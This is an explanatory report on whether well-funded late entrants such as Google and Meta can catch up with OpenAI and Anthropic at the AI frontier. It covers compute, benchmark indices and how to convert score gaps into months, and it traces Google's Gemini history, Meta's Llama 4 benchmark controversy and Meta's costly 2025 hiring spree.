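# Whether well-funded late entrants can catch up with specialist frontier AI labs

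## How the gap between AI developers is measured, and what closing it takes

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems released by a given date. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have been at or near the frontier for most of the time since 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. Both count as specialist labs because building frontier models is their main business. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which are much richer, each began or restarted a serious effort to build frontier models after others already led. Newer companies, such as Elon Musk's xAI, also joined in. These late entrants could draw on large profits, existing data centres or very rich backers. How close they have come depends a good deal on how the gap is measured and what counts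 as catching up.

### How developers make a frontier model

Training runs in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, often with images and other data mixed in. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make its predictions slightly better. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal but makes a poor product, since it may well respond to a question with more questions.

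Developers then train the base model on examples of good answers. After that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the result. With enough of this training, a model learns to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers call these reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

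All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters on any given token, and only those active parameters count. The usual unit for chips is the H100, a processor Nvidia introduced in 2022 that performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A hundred thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak would perform roughly 3 × 10^26 operations.

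The training run that produces a released model usually accounts for less than half the cost of developing it. Full-size runs are too expensive to repeat many times, so researchers test changes to the data, the network design or the scoring of the model's attempts on smaller models, extrapolate the results to full size, and discard most of the ideas. Some large runs also fail, and some finished models are never released. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that experiments of this sort had used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A newcomer therefore needs to budget for more than the final training run, unless it can use the results of other developers' experiments, either from published research or through distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

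The experiments improve compute efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. Two developers with equal numbers of chips can therefore build models that differ widely in capability.

### The two scales

Single benchmarks, as researchers call standard sets of test tasks, wear out quickly. A test that separated the best models in 2023 tells one nothing once they all score 95 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to all the scores at once, in which each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

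expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. If its capability is far above or below that level, its score barely changes with capability, so the result reveals little about how capable it is. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on the same scale even if no single benchmark is informative about both. Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results.

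The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. A ten-point difference should mean the same anywhere on the scale, but a score of 160 is not a third better than 120. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluator METR measures, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. At that rate, a model seven points ahead of one that manages one-hour tasks would manage tasks of about two hours and 40 minutes.

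The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs models through a fixed set of tests and calculates a weighted average score out of 100. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. One of the most heavily weighted tests, at 15 per cent, is AA-Briefcase, in which a model works through simulated business projects with thousands of source files and up to 500 steps per task. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the submissions in pairs. The firm converts the results into a chess-style Elo rating, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 earns half of the 15 available points. It uses panels of three judges to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family, but none of the judges are models from Meta, Amazon or xAI.

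Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 on the ECI, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed at about the same level. Three weeks before Fable 5.2's release, the highest score was 169, shared by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 also leads the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, but each task takes 45 minutes and costs $26.54 on average (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

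### Turning points into months

Most people find a gap in months easier to grasp than a gap in points. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the models that held the record when they came out, and found that the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without the new reasoning training. Fourteen points a year is a little under 1.2 points a month, which gives a simple conversion:

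months behind = 12 × (frontier score − model's score) / 14

A model seven points behind is therefore six months behind. At the older pace of 6 points a year, the same gap would have been fourteen months, so the conversion from points to months depends on the period. The size and date of the change in pace are a little uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, before the first reasoning models, and estimated the acceleration at 90 per cent.

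A second measure of the gap is a developer's lag, the time between when the frontier first reached a score and when that developer reached it. This often gives a different answer. For example, xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 with an ECI of 146.9, when the leader, OpenAI's o3-pro, scored 147.5. The gap of 0.6 points converts to about two weeks. But OpenAI had already passed Grok 4's score with o3 on April 16, so the lag by date was 2.8 months.

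The two figures differ because the record rises in steps, while the conversion assumes a steady rate. Between April and July 2025 the record rose by only half a point, so the conversion made the follower look closer than it was by date. A sudden jump has the opposite effect. A developer whose best model scored 169 was level with the record on November 8, 2026. A day later it was five points behind, or about four months by the conversion, although its model was no worse and its lag by date in reaching 169 had not changed.

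Measuring the gap by dates also has a weakness, because a tiny difference in score can change the lag by months. A model released on August 13, 2026 with a score of 155.0 would have matched GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07, December 2025), putting it eight months behind. With a score of 155.2, it would have passed GPT-5.2 Pro and been compared with GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) instead, putting it six months behind. No one can measure these models to a fifth of a point. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Grok 4 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, a range equal to almost three months of progress. So a lag of "six months" is best read as roughly four to eight, and a difference of a few weeks between two developers means very little.

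The slope may also be out of date. Epoch's line, fitted to data from September 1, gives about 168 for early November 2026, with a 90 per cent range up to about 174. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. If progress at the frontier has sped up, dividing by 14 overstates the gap in months.

### Where the scores mislead

Part of Fable 5.2's distance from the line may come from how the index is calculated, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, which changes old scores. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by late October it was 169. Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 in the September data and 152 in a later listing, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The best score of any model in that listing is 173, so the record has probably fallen by a point. Shifts of one to three points are small compared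 with two years of progress, but large compared with the gaps between the leading developers.

The Artificial Analysis index changes more abruptly, since the firm replaces tests that have become too easy. When it introduced version 4.0, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported, though no model had got worse. In version 4.1, announced in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Fable 5 led with 60, and the most heavily weighted test, at 20 per cent, was a set of professional tasks called GDPval-AA. Version 5.0.1 leaves that test out. The difference between June's 60 and November's 65 therefore cannot be read as five points of progress, though scores from the same version and date can be compared. Raschka, a machine-learning writer who keeps a gallery of these scores, stores the date of each data pull for this reason.

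Developers also know which benchmarks count and can choose training tasks that resemble them, so that scores rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, the published gap between open and closed models is smaller than the real one. One might suspect the same of any late entrant with investors to convince, but showing it would take a test that the developer could not have prepared for.

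Companies' own figures call for a different sort of caution, because each company chooses which comparisons to print in a launch announcement. OpenAI, for instance, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7 per cent in about 75 minutes for its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures may be accurate, but they don't show how Astra compares with models from Anthropic or Google. The ECI draws partly on such reports. Epoch tries to offset the selection by adding its own test runs and independent leaderboards, whose operators publish both good and bad results.

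Finally, scores cover only the models that outsiders can test. A lab may hold back its strongest model for months or restrict who can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Such safeguards can affect the score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, it found that about 8 per cent of the tasks went to a weaker Claude model instead. Nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate Mythos 5 independently, the article adds, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. A week after its release in June 2026, Fable 5 led the index but was temporarily unavailable to all customers. A late entrant that matches the best public model may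 therefore still trail the best existing model, by an amount that only the lab that built it knows.

### Four meanings of catching up

People who say a company "has caught up" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A matching score on an index is the easiest form of parity to establish. Despite the faults just listed, it is a real achievement, and no developer reaches it by tuning alone.

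Matching the leaders on real work is harder to do and to verify. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do, from designing graphics to planning research, with one attempt at each and no human help. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent of the marks, and none of the six reliably met Epoch's standard for its employees. The open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks, where the closed ones did best. Eleven tasks at one institute are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if some models' index scores overstate their ability. A repeat in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra again found no model that met the employee standard.

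A late entrant also has to hold its position after catching up. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set or raised the ECI record, about one every seven or eight weeks. A company that draws level and then needs nine months for its next model will spend most of those months behind. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models when it came out in November 2025, but later ranked 65th of 248. Anthropic stayed near the top only because it kept releasing better models, and a late entrant has to do the same. Three or four strong releases in a row suggest that a company has built the research organisation needed to produce them, whereas a single one may reflect a lucky training run or borrowed knowledge.

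Leading means reaching a level first. OpenAI set ten of those thirteen records, Google two and Anthropic one, so Google is the only late entrant on the list. But an overall lead may not decide much. OpenAI models held the ECI record throughout the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion amid fast-growing demand for coding and agents. Lee's breakdown puts GPT-6 Astra first overall and first in mathematics, but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks but describes it as bad at software engineering. A contender might lead in the one field that customers pay for without ever topping an index.

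### What money can buy: chips and researchers

Money is hardly the constraint for the largest companies. In October 2026, Fortune put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

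These sums are not directly comparable. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment that last for years, while OpenAI's $50 billion is mostly rent. More importantly, customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use a good part of what Amazon, Google and Microsoft build. Amazon's largest AI campus, for example, houses much of Anthropic's compute. A cloud company's capital spending can therefore rise steeply because of growth at its own lab or at rival labs.

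The number of chips each lab can use is a better measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates this number for the end of 2025, converting every type of chip into the equivalent number of H100s. Epoch warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual data.

| Developer | AI chips at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Share available for frontier models |
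|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million, mostly rented | nearly all |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more, mostly rented | nearly all |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | nearly all |
| Google | about 5 million owned, perhaps 4 million in operation | probably a little under half |
| Meta | about 2.3 million owned | roughly half |

By then, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide, and perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers together probably used less than half of those.

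Google owned about three times as many chips as OpenAI rented. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, and search, advertising and video recommendations use some of the rest. That leaves somewhat less than 2 million of its 4 million chips for its AI lab, Google DeepMind, so Epoch cannot tell whether the lab had more or less compute than OpenAI. Meta's frontier lab probably had less, since Instagram and Facebook also need chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch has no estimate for Microsoft's or Amazon's in-house efforts. The large hardware advantage that people attribute to the technology giants is much smaller, and may disappear, if one counts only the chips their model developers can use.

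A late entrant's advantage in computing power also shrinks over time. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. With better chips, that meant its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two specialists' joint share started at 20 per cent and grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, not a forecast. A late entrant may also rent its spare chips to a specialist. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its first large data centre, and part of its second, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

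Researchers are the hardest of the inputs to price. A company can hire them individually, buy their employer, or strike a licence-and-hire deal, in which it pays to license a start-up's technology and takes on most of the staff without buying the company. Besides their skill, people who have spent years at a leading lab bring knowledge of which experiments failed, which saves a newcomer the compute it would use to repeat them. Researchers also want compute for their own work. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recruited for a new lab in 2025, he offered enormous pay packages and promised "industry-leading levels of compute". A company short of either chips or good researchers gets less out of the other, because researchers can test few ideas without chips, and without good researchers the chips are used to test the wrong ideas.

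## Google: from Bard to Gemini

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on March 21, 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Two years later, on March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its first model to hold the ECI record. Google has since lost the record, regained it with Gemini 3 Pro and lost it again. In September 2026 it was as many ECI points behind the record as it had been in Bard's first months.

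The table compares Google's main releases with the record at the time. Epoch AI is the source for every row but the last, which uses later figures from Mantell and Stewart. The table converts points to months at a rate of 6 points a year up to May 2024 and 14 points a year afterwards.

| Google model | Date | ECI | Record at the time | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (largest version) | May 2023 | 114.7 | GPT-4, 126.2 | 11.5 behind | 23 |
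| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 116.9 | GPT-4, 126.2 | 9.3 behind | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | 1.6 behind | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated | September 2024 | 132.7 | o1-mini, 136.6 | 3.9 behind | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | o1, 142.7 | 2.0 ahead | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 2.8 ahead | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 1.6 behind | 1 |
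| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.4 behind | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 166 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 169 | 3 behind | 3 |

### Two years to the record

Bard began badly. In February 2023 Google's own advertisement showed it making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. The chatbot ran on a small version of LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had demonstrated in 2021 but never released. LaMDA has no ECI score, and the nearest model with one is PaLM 2, which Google put into Bard in May. The largest version of PaLM 2 scored 11.5 points below GPT-4, with a 90 per cent interval for its score of 106 to 127. Google was therefore probably well behind, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

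On April 20, 2023, Google announced that it was merging its two AI labs, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The merged lab's first large model, Gemini 1.0, came out in December in three sizes. Google announced that the largest, Ultra, had scored 90 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its researchers had sampled 32 worked answers to each question and, where enough of them agreed, used the most common one. OpenAI had reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 using a simpler procedure, under which Ultra scored 83.7 per cent. The public could not use Ultra until February 2024. Google put the middle size, Pro, into Bard at once, but Pro's ECI was only two points higher than PaLM 2's.

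A week after Ultra's release, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model. According to Google's technical report, the model roughly matched Ultra with much less training compute. It could also take in up to a million tokens, against 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Claude 2.1. In one test, researchers gave it a grammar book and a word list for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. It learned to translate about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Long context was the first feature on which a Gemini model clearly led, though it does little to improve scores on short questions.

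By May 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed GPT-4's original score, fourteen months late, and was 1.6 points short of the new leader, GPT-4o. Google had gained ten points in five months. It had also been lucky in its timing, because the record had risen by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024. If the frontier had been moving at its later pace of 14 points a year, it would have been at about 142 by May 2024, and the same Gemini model would have been 15 points behind. (Google might have moved faster too in such a period, so this is only a rough guide.)

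In September 2024, an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than every earlier model without reasoning training, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But twelve days earlier, OpenAI had released o1-mini, which scored four points higher. The full o1 followed in December and widened OpenAI's lead to more than seven points. Google then trained reasoning models too, and on March 25, 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two points higher than o1, though the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap. OpenAI regained the top score with o3 on April 16.

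### A second lead, a slump and a recovery

Google retook the lead on November 18, 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro. Its previous best model had trailed GPT-5 Pro by 4.5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro led by 2.8. OpenAI regained the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2 Pro. Based on the release dates in Epoch's data, Google's two periods in the lead totaled 39 days.

The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked differently depending on the index. It was 1.6 points behind GPT-5.3 Codex on the ECI when it came out in February 2026. But it ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, with 57 points to 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

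Google then went more than seven months without releasing a model above its Flash class, the smaller and cheaper line. Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and 3.6 Flash in July both scored slightly less than February's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, scored 157. By the end of that month, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had both come out and scored 169, which left Google 12 points behind. That gap is about ten months by the usual conversion, or seven counting from March, when GPT-5.4 Pro passed 157. Google's customers had no better Google model to use, though comparing Flash models with other labs' largest models is a little unfair to Google's researchers, who were working on something bigger. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report of months of delays and a change of leadership at DeepMind.

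Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the bigger model on September 30 for coding, office work and cyber defence. Selected users got it first, and everyone else got it on October 13. Argon closed three-quarters of the ECI gap. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 on the firm's index, level with GPT-6 Astra. Four weeks later the firm released version 5 of the index, with harder tests and more private ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Argon 50 on the new version, behind five OpenAI and Anthropic models led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Argon's parity with the leaders therefore depended partly on which tests were in the index.

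Google had a stronger model ready the next day. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon, which only selected users could access, scored 59, one point above Opus 5.5. Carbon led on four of the nine tests, mostly in science, knowledge and complex reasoning. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects, it was behind models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot. Carbon led the index for twelve days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

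Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks it third with a score of 61, behind Fable 5.2 (65) and GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon was available to the public from the start. It costs $6.44 per task, about a quarter as much as Fable 5.2, and takes 21 minutes rather than 45. Google was releasing models far more often than in the spring, but a few weeks is too short a time to show that it can keep up the pace.

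### Chips and computing power

Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs, and has used them in its data centres since 2015. This lets it avoid Nvidia's profit margin and design chips, networks and software together. Google's technical reports confirm that it trained the Gemini models on TPUs, and they describe one benefit, which is less training time lost to chip failures. In a very large training run, chips fail every day, and the whole job may have to stop and restart from a saved copy. Google's engineers kept extra copies of the model's state in the chips' memory, so that a failed section could recover from a healthy one. Google reported that the share of time spent on useful work rose from 85 per cent in the largest PaLM-era run to 97 per cent for Gemini 1.0, which is about 14 per cent more training from the same hardware.

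This gain is far too small to explain the recovery by itself. Google also trained PaLM and PaLM 2 on TPUs, and those models fell behind. OpenAI set most of its records with Nvidia chips. Google also shares the advantage with competitors, since Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in a single quarter (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November 11), but some of those chips will go to Google's rivals.

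Gemini's low prices are also weak evidence. Google halved the prices of Argon and Carbon at launch, and a company with large profits elsewhere can sell below cost for a long time to win customers. At full price, Carbon cost $7.76 per task, less than Opus 5.5 ($10.04) but more than GPT-6 Astra ($6.25).

### One lab instead of two

The case for the merger is stronger, because the separation had left the company paying for two sets of large training runs at nearly the same time. An earlier run of the ECI that goes back to 2021 includes models that Google never released. DeepMind announced Gopher on December 8, 2021, and the other half of the company announced GLaM five days later. In 2022, DeepMind published Chinchilla on March 29 and Google Research published PaLM on April 4.

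The two halves had also used compute differently. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took 2.5 × 10^24 operations by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with less than a quarter of the compute. DeepMind's researchers had found that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text, and that about 20 tokens per parameter worked best. PaLM had 1.4 tokens per parameter, and by DeepMind's rule the same compute would have suited a model of about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives Chinchilla 111.0 and PaLM 114.6, a gap of fewer than four points despite PaLM's use of over four times the compute, though both scores are very uncertain. A single team would have been more likely to apply DeepMind's rule to the larger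 amount of compute.

Meanwhile OpenAI was putting its effort into one model. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are around 2 × 10^25 operations, eight times PaLM's. Estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra are more than twice GPT-4's. Google had plenty of chips before the merger, but it had not put so many of them into one training run.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, tells much the same story. He recalls writing a one-page memo arguing that it was stupid to split computing power, people and ideas among several efforts, and he says the name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers to the two labs. Dean helped bring about the merger and has led Gemini since, so he is not a neutral judge, but the paired releases of 2021 and 2022 support his account. The merger alone did not produce quick results. Its first model came after eight months, and the version most people could use was still far behind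 on the ECI.

### The researchers who stayed and the ones Google bought back

Google already employed a large share of the people who knew how to build such models. In 2017, eight of its researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. All eight had left by the end of 2023, but hundreds of others with long experience had stayed. Oriol Vinyals, a technical lead of Gemini who had been at the company for over a decade, attributed Gemini 3's gains to better pre-training and post-training (everything after the base model). Sebastian Borgeaud, who led its pre-training, described many improvements by a large team and no single breakthrough. Staff have reasons to praise their team and to keep the details secret, but their account is more consistent with years of accumulated research experience than with a recently purchased solution.

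Google's best-known purchase brought back Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper. According to Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), Shazeer left in 2021 after Google would not approve the release of Meena, a chatbot he had worked on. He co-founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired him back, along with his co-founder and some of the start-up's researchers. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini.

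The main evidence that Shazeer's return helped is that Google set both of its ECI records while he was there. But the rise from 117 to 127 points came before he returned. The updated Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat all earlier models that lacked reasoning training, came out less than eight weeks after the deal, when most of the work must have been finished. Reasoning training was also raising scores at every leading lab in the following months. His return may have made a large difference to Gemini 2.5 and 3, but the dates do not show it, and no published experiment separates his contribution from anyone else's.

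The effect of the money did not last either. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, less than two years after coming back. Huxiu blames his departure on slow product reviews involving several departments, much the same complaint as in 2021. His departure cannot explain the whole slump, since Google had already gone four months without a new Pro model. Its effect on Gemini 4 is hard to judge, because Argon appeared only three and a half months later and he may well have helped to design it.

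In July 2025 Google made a second large deal, with Windsurf, the maker of a popular AI tool for programmers. OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf, but the purchase fell through. Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired the company's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its engineers. In November the new hires launched Antigravity, a Google coding tool in which AI agents do much of the work.

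Since the Windsurf deal, Google has at least improved measurably in coding agents, an area where Artificial Analysis says it had historically underperformed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released seven months after the deal, scored only 4 per cent on a test of work in a computer terminal, and Argon scored 57 per cent. In November 2026, Neon running in Antigravity scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's coding-agent index, against 58 for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The index scores the model and the tool together, so a better model may account for most of the improvement. If the Windsurf engineers contributed, the benefit took over a year to appear.

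### Whether Google shows that money is enough

Google started with much more than money, which weakens its frequent use as proof that a rich company can buy its way to the frontier. It had published the Transformer, done much of the early work on mixture-of-experts models and designed several generations of chips. In the ECI run that covers unreleased models, Google's GLaM, from December 2021, scored 109.0, while OpenAI's InstructGPT, released a month later, scored 104.6. In spring 2022, Google's PaLM was four points below GPT-3.5, with wide and overlapping intervals. Google was about level with OpenAI then, but the public could not use its models.

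Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, gave a similar explanation at Stanford in December 2025. He admitted that Google had invested too little after the Transformer paper and had been too scared to release chatbots that said dumb things. He credited the recovery to Google's long record of neural-network research and its own chips.

In early 2022, Google could fairly be described as behind in product but not in knowledge. That was less true in 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, and Google's PaLM 2 still fell well short of it in May 2023. Google knew most of the published science, but it lacked a model of that size and the practical lessons that come from training one. It had to build and release several models before it caught up.

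Google's old advantages probably don't fully explain its recovery, because it already had the chips, the researchers and the money in March 2023 and still needed two years to take the record. In between, it mostly changed how it used them. It merged its labs, trained much larger models and released them to the public every few months. Other companies can copy those decisions, and a rich one with good managers might not need ten years of its own research first. But Google's history also suggests that money isn't enough, since it was already one of the richest companies in the world while it was falling behind. The slump of 2026 is further evidence of this, because Google's spending rose steeply throughout.

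A company with a similar budget but little research experience would probably need at least two years to catch up, unless it can get the missing knowledge from others' papers, staff or models. Google also did most of its catching up while the record was barely rising. A newcomer in late 2026 has to catch up with a frontier that is advancing more than twice as fast.

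## Meta: Llama 4, the 2025 hiring spree and the Muse models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was close to the frontier before it fell back. It opened an AI research lab in 2013, and from 2023 it released a series of open-weight language models called Llama. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, came near GPT-4o on many benchmarks in July 2024. Meta had ample money and chips for the next generation, Llama 4. It earned $62 billion in profit that year, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100 chips. The new models still failed, and he responded by hiring a new team at enormous cost. In October 2026 Meta was two points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis changed its tests, and the gap grew to at least eight points.

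### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and announced a third model, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three are mixture-of-experts models. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, with 17 billion active, and Behemoth was to have nearly two trillion, with 288 billion active. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, assuming the usual six per active parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B had taken 3.8 × 10^25, or seventeen times as many. Meta was therefore relying mainly on Behemoth, whose outputs it also used to train Maverick.

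At launch, Meta advertised that Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. But Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. LMArena's operators complained that Meta had not followed their policy as they understood it, and published more than 2,000 of the contests. The version that people could download came 32nd when they tested it. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted using unreleased versions, each tuned for particular tasks, to raise its benchmark scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit". Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

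*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on LMArena before the Llama 4 launch. Picking the highest-scoring version inflates the score even if none was tuned for the leaderboard. If 27 versions are equally good and their measured ratings differ only by chance, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above their true rating.

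Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to make it much better than its predecessors. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back after poor internal results. If Meta trained Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens, the size of the data set it described, the training took about 5 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the outside estimates for GPT-4.

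### The price of a new team

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that sells human-labelled training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On June 30 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new organisation for all of Meta's AI work, with Wang as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg's memo listed eleven recruits from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and soon became the lab's chief scientist.

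The Scale stake cost the equivalent of about a fifth of Meta's capital spending for the year. It's unclear what Meta got for the money besides Wang and a few colleagues. OpenAI and Google, both Scale customers, moved to end their work with the company after the deal. TechCrunch reported in August that researchers in Meta's new lab preferred data from Scale's competitors, although Meta denied there was a quality problem.

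Reports of the pay offers vary widely, and Meta disputed several of them:

| Reported offer | Who reported it | What was disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses of $100 million for OpenAI staff, and more than that in yearly pay | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a podcast | Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that Altman was being dishonest, since only a few senior posts commanded such sums and they were not signing bonuses |
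| Up to $300 million over four years, to at least ten OpenAI researchers | Wired | Meta said that reports had misrepresented the size and structure of its packages |
| About $250 million over four years, to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher | New York Times | – |
| Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines | Wall Street Journal | Meta called the description inaccurate and ridiculous |

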